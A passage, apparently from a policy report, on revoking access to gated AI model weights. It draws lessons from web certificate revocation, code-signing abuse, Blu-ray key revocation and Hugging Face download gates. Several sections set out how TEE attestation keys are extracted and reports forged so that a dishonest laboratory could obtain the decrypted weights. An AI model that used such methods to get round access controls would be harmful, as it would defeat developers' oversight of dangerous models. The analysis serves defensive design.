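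The developer can withdraw permission from a single server, from a laboratory, or from everyone who uses a certain chip, program or model. Suppose each of the 200 laboratories has eight approved servers, or 1,600 in all. Half run the same GPU firmware version, and three-quarters run the same version of the serving software.

| What the developer revokes | Possible reason | Servers stopped |
|---|---|---|
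| One machine | Someone extracted its attestation key | 1 |
| One recipient | Laboratory 12 misused the model | 8 |
| A firmware version | A flaw exposes GPU memory | 800 |
| A software measurement | The serving software can export the weights | 1,200 |
| A model version | Tests reveal a dangerous ability | 1,600 |
| An issuing authority | A thief has the key that certifies the machines | Up to 1,600 |

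A flaw in firmware or software can affect honest and dishonest laboratories alike. The developer could approve a repaired version first and give everyone a week to install it before revoking the old one, so that few servers would stop. But a dishonest laboratory could use that week to copy the weights, and the announcement might help it find the flaw. If the flaw exposes the weights, the developer should probably revoke the old version at once, because the other laboratories can make up a lost week but nobody can take back a copied model.

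Revoking an issuing authority can affect people who have nothing to do with the model. NVIDIA's product-line certificate covers every GPU of one type, so revoking it would break attestation for every customer who uses that GPU. Websites have a similar problem on a smaller scale, since several domains can share one certificate. *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025) notes that revoking it for one domain may cut off the others. Each GPU also has its own certificate, so the developer can instead have the key broker refuse only that one.

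### Lists, status queries and expiry dates

A certificate authority issues a website's certificate and can revoke it. The traditional method is a certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file containing the serial numbers of revoked certificates. A browser can store the list and check it without a connection, but the stored copy may be days out of date, as *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026) points out.

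Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser queries the authority about one certificate and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", so it doesn't have to download a long list. However, the browser has to connect to the authority, which learns which site the user is visiting. A variant called stapling removes both problems by having the website fetch a recent answer about its own certificate and send it with the certificate.

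A short-lived certificate needs no separate revocation message. The authority simply declines to issue the next one.

| Method | Main weakness on the web | Equivalent for laboratory 12 |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | The browser's copy may be old | The server stores a list of revoked machines and software |
| OCSP | The authority must be reachable | The server asks the broker each time it loads the model |
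| Stapling | Few websites adopted it | The server presents a recent signed statement of its approval |
| Short-lived certificate | The authority must keep issuing new ones | The server renews a lease |

If a browser can't find out whether a site's certificate has been revoked, it can either fail open, which means loading the page anyway, or fail closed, which means blocking a site that is probably harmless. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome et al., 2015) explains that browser makers often chose to fail open because users would blame the browser for a page that didn't load. An attacker on the same wireless network can then easily defeat the check by blocking the query, which leads the browser to accept the revoked certificate.

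Laboratory 12 could simply unplug its own network cable, so a gate that fails open would offer no protection against a dishonest recipient.

The developer can avoid much of this by having the broker make the check. The broker needs the current list of revoked recipients and machines, but the laboratories don't. *How to design a Public Key Infrastructure* (2024), a proposal for a central bank's digital currency, recommends considering direct notice of compromised certificates instead of CRLs or OCSP, because the number of certificates is limited. A developer with 200 laboratories could also give direct notice, by telephoning all of them in a day.

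The broker depends on one outside source, the NVIDIA service that reports revoked GPU certificates. If the broker failed closed whenever that service was down, no laboratory could load the model during the outage. Accepting an answer from the previous day would be a reasonable compromise. Unlike the attacker on the wireless network, laboratory 12 doesn't control the connection between the broker and NVIDIA, so it can't block the answers.

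### How browsers treated revoked certificates in 2015

Liu and colleagues studied how authorities revoke website certificates and how browsers respond. They collected about 5.1 million valid certificates from 74 scans of the internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. To see which certificates had been revoked, they downloaded 2,800 certificate revocation lists (CRLs) every day for six months. They then tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system on 244 cases, with a revoked certificate or an unreachable status server in different places.

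By the end of the study, authorities had revoked more than 8% of unexpired certificates. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw made public in April 2014 that could expose a server's private key. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1%. Revocation was therefore common, and a system that handled it badly would put many users at risk.

Web browsers did not reliably check whether a website's certificate had been revoked. Mobile browsers did not check at all, and every desktop browser except Internet Explorer trusted a certificate when it could not obtain the revocation information. Google sent Chrome a selected list of revocations, but the list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

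The size of the revocation lists was part of the explanation. Each entry in a certificate revocation list (CRL) took up 38 bytes on average, but some authorities had revoked so many certificates that the largest list reached 76 megabytes. A gated model would not have this problem, because a list of all 1,600 approved servers would take up about 61 kilobytes.

Website owners set a more worrying precedent. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a month after Heartbleed, only about 13% of the owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. These owners had a strong reason to act because they were potential victims themselves. A laboratory that suspected a break-in might be even slower, because it could lose access to the model by reporting it. It would help if the developer promised a quick replacement key to laboratories that report a theft.

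A certificate authority can also fail to complete a large revocation. In 2020, Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, found a fault in one of the checks it runs before issuing certificates. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) reports that Let's Encrypt announced it would revoke more than 3 million certificates but revoked 1.7 million. A developer that had to stop all 1,600 servers at once would face similar pressure to make exceptions.

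### What browsers and certificate authorities do now

Since then, the web has largely stopped using live status queries. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, made OCSP optional in August 2023, according to ISRG, the non-profit behind Let's Encrypt. Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query told the authority which website someone at a particular internet address was visiting. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Google Trust Services set 1 May 2026 as the date for ending its OCSP support, after some customers asked for more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

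Few security specialists regretted the loss of OCSP. In *The Slow Death of OCSP*, Ristić (2025) judged that the way browsers used the protocol was not making anyone more secure.

The privacy objection is weaker for a gated model because the broker already knows who the 200 laboratories are, and a daily renewal reveals only that a server is running. The objection would be stronger if laboratories needed permission for every query, because the timing of the queries could reveal what a hospital or a security team was doing.

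Mozilla, which makes Firefox, went back to lists and found a way to make them small, which its paper *CRLite* describes. Public logs record the certificates that authorities issue, so Mozilla knows in advance which certificates a browser might encounter. It builds a compact filter that matches every revoked certificate but also some good ones by mistake. It can find all those mistakes beforehand, so it adds a second filter to correct them. Firefox stores both filters, updates them every 12 hours and checks certificates without contacting anyone.

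| Method | Data | Revocations covered |
|---|---|---|
| All CRLs, downloaded daily | 300 MB a day | All |
| Chrome's selected list | 600 kB a day | About 1% |
| CRLite | 300 kB a day | All |

Mozilla turned CRLite on for desktop users with Firefox 137 and has since prepared it for Firefox for Android. Its list is more current and more complete than anything Liu and colleagues found in 2015, which shows that some of the failures they measured were solvable engineering problems. The broker for 200 laboratories does not need this compression, but a regulator that licensed millions of chips might. CRLite relies on a complete register, and the regulator would likewise need one of everything it had approved.

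The other change is toward shorter lifetimes. In April 2025, the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to reduce the maximum life of a website certificate from 398 days to 47. The limit is 200 days from March 2026, 100 from March 2027 and 47 from March 2029 (Helme, *Shorter certificates are coming*). Let's Encrypt already offers 160-hour certificates. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, calls revocation "an unreliable system" that can leave users exposed until a certificate expires. If a thief steals a key at a random time and the browser ignores the revocation, a 398-day certificate works for another 199 days on average, and a 160-hour certificate for a little over three days. DigiCert, another certificate authority, notes that since 2023 the rules have not required CRL or OCSP support for certificates that expire within seven days.

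A lease on a model works on the same principle. The web's experience supports using one, but also shows how hard it is to get people to accept frequent renewal. The 160-hour certificates are optional, and Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because many customers have not automated their renewals. As of July 2026, Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reported that the vast majority of its certificates were valid for 90 days.

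Frequent renewal also makes everyone more dependent on the issuer. On 21 July 2025, an operating system upgrade disabled Let's Encrypt's domain-name lookup servers. Let's Encrypt could not issue certificates normally for almost eight hours, although some customers regained service sooner. Its *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025) traces the failure to the last of four such servers, after which all four stopped answering queries about outside names. Having four servers did not help because they all failed in the same way. On 8 May 2026, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours after finding a problem with a new root certificate, though existing certificates continued to work, according to VPNCentral's *Let's Encrypt Restores Certificate Issuance After Cross-Signed Root Incident* (2026).

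An eight-hour outage is 5% of a 160-hour certificate lifetime, so it would not affect a website that renews a day early. If laboratories renewed 24-hour leases at the last moment, the same outage would interrupt about a third of the 200 laboratories. A developer could reasonably expect outages of this length, since AI companies have far less experience running such a service than Let's Encrypt.

### Malware that stays trusted after its certificate expires

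Software publishers sign their programs so that Windows can show users who made them. Unlike a website, a program has to keep working for years after its publisher's certificate expires. A timestamping service therefore signs a statement of when the publisher signed the program. If that date falls within the certificate's validity period, Windows keeps accepting the signature indefinitely.

Malware authors steal a publisher's private key or obtain a certificate under a false name. The programs they sign remain trusted, even after the certificate expires, until the authority revokes it.

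Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018) studied 145,582 code-signing certificates in *The Broken Shield*. They checked revocation lists daily from April to September 2017. For 254 revoked certificates, they could compare the revocation date with the date antivirus companies first detected malware signed with that certificate. The delay from detection to revocation ranged from one day to 1,553 days, with a median of 38 and an average of 171. Industry rules gave the authority seven days to revoke a certificate after being alerted, unless the certificate's owner had a good reason for delay.

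The measurement starts when the malware was first detected, which may have been long before anyone told the authority. But it leaves out certificates that the authorities had not revoked, so the average for all abused certificates was probably longer.

Many had gone unnoticed altogether. Kim and colleagues estimated how many with a method that biologists use to count wild animals. If one source finds n₁ abused certificates, a second finds n₂, and p appear in both, then the estimated total is

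N = n₁n₂ / p

Researchers used the overlap between data from the security company Symantec and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to estimate how many abused certificates had not been revoked. If the two sources found 100 and 80 certificates, with 40 in common, the estimate would be 200. The researchers estimated that between 1,004 and 1,786 such certificates were in circulation in a typical week, and that the two sources together had seen only 36.5% of them. Security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate, so the two sources had probably seen an even smaller share.

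Misuse of a gated model would be even harder to discover. Malware has to reach its victims' computers to do harm, and antivirus companies can find it there. Laboratory 12 could ask a model for help with a weapon without sending anything outside its own building. The 30 days assumed earlier for detecting misuse may therefore be too short.

### Choosing the date and the target

When an authority revokes a code-signing certificate, it also has to choose the date from which signatures stop being valid. A hard revocation goes back to the day of issue and invalidates everything the publisher signed with that certificate, including legitimate programs. A soft revocation starts later, ideally on the day of the first abuse. If the authority picks too late a date, malware signed before then stays trusted.

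The authorities often set the wrong revocation date. Kim and colleagues found 45 certificates with dates that were too late, which left 250 pieces of malware valid, although their summary table gives 62 and 402. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with much more data in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Of the 1,354 revoked certificates they could check, 322 (24%) had the wrong date, which left 2,792 malicious files valid. This happened even though authorities had used hard revocation for about 70% of the 1,354.

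A model registry would face the same choice over derived versions. If someone stole the key that laboratory 7 uses to sign its fine-tuned models, the developer would have to decide which of those models to suspend. Suspending only those signed after the suspected theft would spare the laboratory's earlier work, but if the theft happened earlier than suspected, a sabotaged model could stay on the approved list. Since investigators rarely know exactly when a theft occurred, it would be safer to suspend all the laboratory's fine-tuned models and restore each one after checking it.

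Zhao and colleagues collected 3.2 million signed malicious files and found that 11,797 certificates from public authorities had been used to sign them. The authorities had revoked 2,072 of these certificates, or 17.6%. The researchers compare this unfavourably with a rate of 24% in a 2017 study, but that study had only 111 certificates, so the difference could be due to chance. When the paper was written, 91,346 of the malware files still passed Microsoft's signature check.

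In many cases the authorities can no longer revoke an abused certificate. Windows expects the revocation list to be signed with the private key of the intermediate certificate that issued the publisher's certificate. Once the intermediate certificate expires, the authority may have to destroy that key, and then it can't sign a new list. Zhao and colleagues call certificates that can no longer be revoked "ghost certificates". They counted 3,789 among the 9,725 abused certificates that authorities had not revoked, including 411 from authorities that had closed. One authority confirmed to them that it couldn't revoke a certificate for this reason.

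Kim and colleagues found 13 revocation lists that were never available during their study. One list's address belonged to a reseller that had left the business and let its domain lapse. Windows treats a certificate as valid when it can't reach the revocation list, so users saw no warning.

Leases would reverse the consequences. If the developer of a gated model went bankrupt and its broker closed, every server would stop at its next renewal, and the harm would fall on honest laboratories. The developer would need to arrange for another organisation to take over the broker and its keys.

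Shorter certificate lifetimes are likely to help less with signed malware than with websites. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot CSC-31* (2025) cut the maximum life of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting in March 2026. But a timestamp keeps the signature on old malware valid after the certificate expires. Also, in Zhao and colleagues' data, 84% of the certificates that abusers obtained with stolen or invented identities were issued for one year, which the new limit would still allow.

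Abusers also prepare for revocation by holding several certificates. Zhao and colleagues grouped certificates that appeared to belong to the same holder, and found that 59% of the 23,252 abused certificates from public authorities belonged to such groups. Some holders changed only the punctuation in a company name or replaced a capital I with a small L. The largest group had 784 certificates under 337 names, and authorities had revoked fewer than 1% of those certificates. Most of that group's files were unwanted advertising software, which authorities may treat less seriously, but Zhao and colleagues also documented 315 cases of malware that used multiple certificates to get around revocation.

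The developer of a gated model should therefore bar the organisation and everyone who controls it, as well as revoking its key. Otherwise a barred laboratory could apply again as a new organisation. Comparing public keys would catch an applicant that reused its old key, but only 3% of the abused certificates shared a key with another. The developer would have to check who owns and runs each laboratory, which is feasible for 200 applicants but much harder for the users of a popular image model.

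### How Blu-ray discs exclude a player

Blu-ray's copy protection, AACS (Advanced Access Content System), resembles a gated model more closely than certificates do, because the customer owns both the encrypted copy and the machine that decrypts it, and some customers want to extract the content. Film studios, electronics makers and software companies developed AACS together.

Every player contains a set of secret device keys. Every disc contains an encrypted film and a media key block, which holds several encrypted copies of a media key, M. The player looks for a copy that one of its device keys can decrypt. It then uses M, together with an identifier on the disc, to decrypt the film.

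Manufacturers sell millions of players, so a separate entry for each would take up too much space. AACS gives players keys for groups instead. In a simplified version with eight players, each player has a key shared by all eight, a key for its group of four, a key for its pair and a key of its own. A disc then needs only one entry:

Encrypt(K₁₋₈, M)

If someone extracts the keys of player 5, new discs carry three entries instead:

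Encrypt(K₁₋₄, M)

Encrypt(K₇₋₈, M)

Encrypt(K₆, M)

Each of the other seven players can open one of these, and player 5 can open none. AACS uses a more compact form of this tree, in which excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 entries, however many players there are. At 16 bytes per entry, excluding 1,000 players takes at most about 32 kilobytes.

This approach needs no internet connection, because each new disc carries its own exclusions. But nobody can alter a disc after it leaves the factory, so Player 5 will still play every film released before its exclusion. Disc drives in computers are a partial exception. A drive stores the list of revoked playback programs from the newest disc it has read, and can refuse those programs even when the user inserts an older disc.

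Attackers tested the system within a year of its launch. In December 2006, a programmer using the name muslix64 published software that could decrypt films on HD DVD, a rival format that also used AACS, if the user supplied the keys. Others soon found keys in the memory of playback programs on PCs. In February 2007, someone published a single "processing key", derived from a player's device keys, that worked on every disc released by then.

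The organisation that licenses AACS responded in April by revoking the affected programs, whose users had to install an update before they could play new films. The first discs with the new key block went on general sale in late May, about a week after attackers had defeated it. The revocation worked as designed, since the old keys did not open the new discs. It failed to stop copying because the attackers found another set of keys, and anyone with the published key could still open the earlier discs.

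The playback programs of 2007 kept their keys in ordinary memory. A confidential virtual machine should make keys harder to find, though how much harder depends on the hardware. Once someone had found a key, revocation would have the same limits as before.

### What a new key can protect

The developer could likewise shut laboratory 12 out of the next version of a model, but as with the old discs, the laboratory would keep the version it had already decrypted. Separate wrapped keys for 200 laboratories take up little space. An image model with 10 million home users would need about 2.6 gigabytes of them, which would justify using a tree like the one in AACS.

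Film studios can tolerate this because each film is a separate product. A pirate who has last year's films still lacks this year's, and much of a film's revenue comes soon after its release. A dangerous model doesn't lose its value in the same way. If the first version could already help someone make a toxin, withholding the second would deny them only its improvements. An old image model that produces convincing sexual images of real people would keep producing them.

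Revocation is more useful for a model that goes out of date. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as defenders repair the flaws it can find, so an attacker cut off from new versions would have fewer flaws to exploit over time. Systems that nobody updates would stay vulnerable. Biological design may have no equivalent of a software patch. The developer would need to apply its strictest vetting and hardware requirements to the first model with a given dangerous ability, because stricter rules for later versions would come too late.

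## How well do hardware-held keys resist the machine's owner?

Laboratory 12 would own the server that holds the key, keep it in its own building and have months to tamper with it undisturbed. This is the hardest case for a trusted execution environment (TEE), because chip makers sold TEEs mainly to protect cloud customers from the companies that run the servers.

A cloud company depends on its customers' trust, so it has little reason to take its own servers apart, but a dishonest laboratory would have a strong reason to do so.

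*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, explains that AMD's security model trusts whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. With a gated model, that host is laboratory 12, the party that the developer wants to restrain.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is exactly the threat TEEs are supposed to guard against, but the primer argues that recent physical attacks confirm the decision to leave such attacks out of the threat model. Either way, chip makers do not promise the protection against physical attacks that a gated model needs.

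### What the 2025 attacks recovered

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD servers. The attacker has to attach a device to the server's memory and control its operating system. Laboratory 12 could easily do both. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the device cost less than $1,000 to build, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

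On Intel servers, they extracted the attestation keys from machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign reports for software running outside any TEE. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads with no protection, partly by presenting a report from a different computer as their own. On AMD's newest servers, they recovered a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, although AMD had added a feature to prevent earlier attacks of this kind.

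Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared shortly before, but worked only on servers with an older type of memory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a different attack on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. It uses only software, so a laboratory wouldn't even have to open the server.

| Attack | Hardware | What the researchers obtained | Physical access |
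|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | A key that signs attestation reports | Needed |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory | Needed |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing key on AMD | Needed |
| Attack on EPYC Milan, 2026 | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP | The root secret behind the attestation key | Not needed |

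A developer could refuse to approve the AMD processors in the last row, but avoiding the hardware affected by TEE.fail would be much harder. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6. Intel still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD does too, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue mitigations.

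Chuang and colleagues note that Intel has indicated it can't repair existing processors with an update. The weakness comes from how the chips encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result, so someone who watches the memory can learn from repetitions. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect at most 512 megabytes. The newer design can protect up to a terabyte, and a server needs the larger capacity to protect a 140-gigabyte model. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not currently realistic, partly because stronger encryption would slow the processor down. It proposes instead that an organisation vouch for the machines it controls.

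### Why a stolen attestation key looks genuine

Under the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a server signs a report containing the measurement m of its software, the broker's challenge n and a transport key P. If laboratory 12 had stolen the attestation key from one of its servers, it could sign a false report:

forged report = Sign(m, n, P′)

The measurement m would be that of the approved software, even though the laboratory would not be running it. The private half of P′ would be in ordinary memory. The broker would encrypt the model's key with P′ and send it, because the challenge would be current, the measurement approved and the signature valid. A registry of approved machines would not prevent this, because the stolen key would come from one of the laboratory's eight approved servers.

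Checking the GPU's report as well would not solve the problem. The broker can require this report to contain the current challenge, which would rule out an old report from another computer, but laboratory 12 has real GPUs that could sign a new one.

The laboratory might not need to forge anything, because Chuang and colleagues also took a secret key directly from a protected program without using the stolen attestation key. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by analysing patterns in encrypted data. The serving software holds both a key and the weights, so an attacker could try to steal either.

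The theft would look to the broker like a normal request followed by normal renewals. The broker might detect it if the same processor appeared to be running in two places, but a careful thief would avoid this by switching off the real server. Help Net Security reports that OPAQUE, which released WCM, points to the research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

The developer can revoke the attestation key once someone discovers the theft, but the laboratory would keep the readable weights. A new key would not make the server trustworthy again, since the laboratory could extract that key too.

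### A Blu-ray player that trusted outdated machines

In 2007, attackers found Blu-ray keys in the ordinary memory of PC programs. The film industry then relied on trusted hardware to protect the next format, Ultra HD Blu-ray. CyberLink's PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play these discs on PCs, kept its keys in Intel SGX, an earlier TEE. CyberLink's server sent the keys only to a machine that passed attestation, much as a key broker would.

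Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: SGX.Fail*, used a flaw that had been public since 2018 to extract the attestation key from a laptop processor. With that key, a copy of CyberLink's software running outside SGX could pass as genuine, so CyberLink's server sent it the disc keys. The researchers then played an unmodified disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

Intel had fixed the flaw, and attestation correctly showed that the laptop was out of date, but CyberLink accepted it anyway. Users had to install the fix through the BIOS, the basic software that starts a computer, and many would never have done so. If CyberLink had refused outdated machines, it would have lost much of its market.

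Van Schaik and colleagues measured how quickly six manufacturers offered BIOS updates to fix six serious SGX flaws. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to offer a fix for half of its affected products. Manufacturers' medians ranged from 25 days for HP to 125 for Lenovo. By contrast, research they cite found that 78.8% of flaws in ordinary software had a fix available by the day of disclosure.

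If the laboratories' servers followed the same pattern, a broker that insisted on the fix would still be refusing about 800 of the 1,600 servers after 52 days. Honest laboratories whose servers were refused could do nothing to speed up the process. A developer would face the same pressure as CyberLink to accept outdated machines for a while, although it could more easily press 200 laboratories to update than CyberLink could press millions of film viewers. The Blu-ray case is a closer match for an image model with many home users.

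Intel also dropped SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation, so PCs with those chips can't play Ultra HD discs. Laboratories could similarly lose access to a gated model if a chip maker dropped the TEE that the model's gate requires.

### When the chip maker is slow to withdraw trust

The same researchers studied Secret Network, a blockchain that hides its users' transactions. Every participating computer held the same master key inside SGX, much as all 200 laboratories would hold the same data key. Anyone who extracted the master key from one computer could read every transaction on the network, including past ones.

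On 9 August 2022, other researchers published an SGX flaw that could expose such keys. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as trusted, because Intel wanted to give manufacturers time to distribute the fix. Van Schaik and colleagues bought a vulnerable server, joined the network with it and extracted the master key. Intel had planned to stop trusting unpatched machines by March 2023, but after hearing from the researchers it moved the date to November 2022 for some of those machines.

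According to the researchers' SGX.Fail website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, Secret Network blocked new participants on 4 October, three days after the researchers confirmed the problem and 56 days after the flaw became public. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the computers registered by then were potentially vulnerable. Some owners could still extract the key later because each computer had saved a copy on its disk that its own processor could unlock.

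A model developer could avoid that last problem by keeping the model's key only in memory and requiring a new request after each restart. The developer should also be ready to stop releasing keys to affected machines as soon as a flaw becomes public, without waiting for the chip maker. Neither measure would help against a hardware attack that has no known fix. Secret Network repaired the 2022 flaw, but Chuang and colleagues later showed that TEE.fail could expose its master key again.

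### Models taken from phone apps

Phone apps show how well encryption protects a model on a device the owner controls, without a trusted execution environment (TEE). In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that stored a machine-learning model on the phone, for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. In 602 of these apps (41%), the developer had not encrypted the model, so anyone could copy it from the app's files.

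The researchers then tested 82 apps that appeared to use encryption. They ran each app on their own phone and used a deliberately simple method to look for the decrypted model in memory. They activated the model in 29 apps and extracted it from 18 of those (62%, although their paper gives 66%). Many apps used the same commercial models, so the 18 extractions affected 347 apps.

Extra encryption did not necessarily help. One loan app encrypted its models individually, packed them together and encrypted the package again, but the decrypted models still appeared in memory. Suppliers also had trouble controlling who used their models. Some apps checked a licence before decrypting the model, but developers shipped the licence file with the app, where anyone could copy it. The researchers found 60 cases in which different companies used the same licence, including one licence shared by 12 companies.

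These percentages do not predict how often laboratories would steal a gated model. The researchers chose many of the apps for their popularity and failed to activate the models in most of the apps they tested. The largest model they extracted was only 20 megabytes, and a server's TEE is much harder to read than a phone's ordinary memory. The study better indicates what would happen if a developer distributed an encrypted image model to home computers, whose graphics cards do not support NVIDIA's attestation. A moderately skilled user could probably find the decrypted weights in memory and share them with everyone.

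### What a guarded building adds

Hardware protection still excludes many people who might misuse a model. A $1,000 device is cheap for an organisation, but the attacker also needs a suitable server, physical access to it and a good knowledge of hardware and cryptography. Most people who make abusive images have none of these, though one skilled attacker could extract the model and give it to all of them.

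The difficulty of a physical attack depends heavily on where the server is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of Ritual, a company that uses TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. The review estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, so even a short lapse in security could be enough. But an attacker would have to bring in equipment, attach it to the right server and leave without anyone noticing.

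A developer could therefore require the 200 laboratories to rent approved servers in guarded data centres. Laboratory 12 would then have a motive to steal the model but no physical access, while the cloud company would have the access but little motive. The earlier example gave each laboratory a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, for an 87% chance of at least one leak. Suppose that 180 laboratories moved to guarded data centres and their risk fell to 0.1%, while 20 kept their own servers. The chance of a leak would be

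1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.999¹⁸⁰ ≈ 32%

These rates are also invented, but they show how much of the remaining risk could come from a few private machines. The 20 laboratories alone would account for an 18% chance of a leak.

The broker would need proof that a server was really in a guarded building, which ordinary attestation does not supply. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the location or approving individual processors known to be in secure places. Several projects have begun to do this:

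- Microsoft's cloud signs a statement that a machine is running in its facilities. According to the Ritual employee's review, Google did not yet do so for ordinary confidential virtual machines.
- Intel has designed a way for any hosting company to sign for the processors it controls, but had not released the necessary tools when the review appeared. AMD had announced no equivalent.
- Proof of Cloud, an alliance of companies that use TEEs, sends people to check that a particular processor is where its operator claims. Someone has to check each processor, so this would be easier for 1,600 servers than for millions.

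The review also found that every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or began to do so, rather than rely on attestation alone.

Some laboratories would lose the main benefit of a gated model by moving to the cloud. A hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own premises would have to send them to a rented server, although the TEE should hide them from the cloud company. The developer could instead put a locked, monitored cabinet in the hospital and inspect it regularly. That would be practical for a few important recipients but expensive for all 200.

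### Which adversaries the hardware can stop

Of the possible attackers, an outsider is the least likely to succeed, provided that the broker keeps a list of the machines it has approved. Without a list, an outsider could buy a server, extract its attestation key and pose as an approved recipient. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received its master key. With a list, the outsider would have to attack one of the 1,600 approved servers. Someone who broke into a laboratory's network would still have to defeat the TEE. This protection is valuable, but it fails if the servers have known flaws like the one in AMD's older processors.

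How well hardware-held keys resist a dishonest recipient depends largely on who in the organisation is dishonest. A hospital employee who can send questions to the model but can't enter the server room would find it very hard to copy the weights. The head of a well-equipped laboratory could give someone a server, the necessary equipment and several weeks to extract them. Current TEEs on private premises would at best delay such an attack, so a developer should assume that the weights could leak. If the server were in a guarded data centre, the laboratory head would probably need help from the cloud company's staff.

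An insider at the developer can avoid the recipients' hardware by copying the weights before anyone encrypts them. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping its own copy in a TEE and requiring several people to approve each release of a key, but some employees need to work with the model to train and test it. A separate risk is an insider at the cloud company, such as a technician who has a legitimate reason to open servers for repair and might need only a few minutes alone with one to compromise it.

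A state has the best chance of success because it can use legal powers as well as technical ones. According to the Ritual employee's review, the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records and usually forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The review argues that a government could use such powers to obtain a cloud company's help and perhaps a chip maker's root keys, though it calls the latter speculative. A state could also seize a laboratory's servers and have specialists examine them for as long as necessary. To keep a model from a particular state, the developer would have to avoid approving servers anywhere that state could reach, which would also exclude honest researchers there.

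## What has happened when risky models were gated or taken down?

Developers who wanted to restrict a downloadable model have mostly used simpler methods than protected hardware: approving people before they can download the files, or asking hosting sites to remove copies. Most of the files in the cases below were never encrypted, so these cases are better evidence about download gates and takedowns than about revocable keys.

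### How a download gate works on Hugging Face

Anyone who publishes a model on Hugging Face can put a gate in front of it. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a guide for the site's users, describes the process:

1. The publisher turns on access requests and chooses automatic or manual approval. Automatic approval is the default.
2. The applicant logs in and agrees to share a username and email address. The publisher can add questions, such as the applicant's country or intended use, and a box to tick to accept the terms.
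3. With automatic approval, the applicant gets access at once. With manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each request.
4. The applicant downloads the files in a logged-in browser, or with a program that presents an access token, a secret string that identifies the account.

Unlike the execution tokens described earlier, this token authorises the download but has no effect on the model afterwards.

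The publisher can reject a user at any time, even after approving them. A newer version of the guide adds a "reset", which cancels an approval and makes the user apply again. Neither action affects files the user already has. Exoscale, a cloud company that runs models for its customers, needs the customer's token only when it first imports a gated model, and then uses its own stored copy. If the developer rejected laboratory 12 a month later, the laboratory could keep using that copy.

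Hugging Face grants access to individuals, not organisations. If several people at laboratory 12 had each obtained access, the developer would have to find and reject every one of their accounts. It could start from Hugging Face's list of applicants, which gives each person's name, email address, status and date of request. This list is a modest version of the registry described earlier, but it doesn't record machines or derived models. According to Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections*, organisations that pay for a business subscription can also group their models, so that rejecting a user once blocks them from every model in the group.

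The list is only as reliable as the details applicants enter. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, found that hosting sites did not verify contact details, and suggested that such a gate might be more "friction theatre" than a real barrier to abuse. A rejected applicant could open a second account under another name. A publisher can run stronger checks itself and send Hugging Face the names of those who pass, but Gorwa and Veale doubt that small developers have the money or motivation.

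Hugging Face recommends gates for models with both beneficial and harmful uses, but its staff once judged a gate inadequate for such a model. In 2022, a researcher uploaded a text model he had trained on posts from a 4chan board known for hate speech. Gorwa and Veale recount that Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the features that let visitors try it in a browser. The staff eventually blocked it completely because they could not identify a gate or licence that would ensure people used it only for research.

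### The LLaMA leak of 2023

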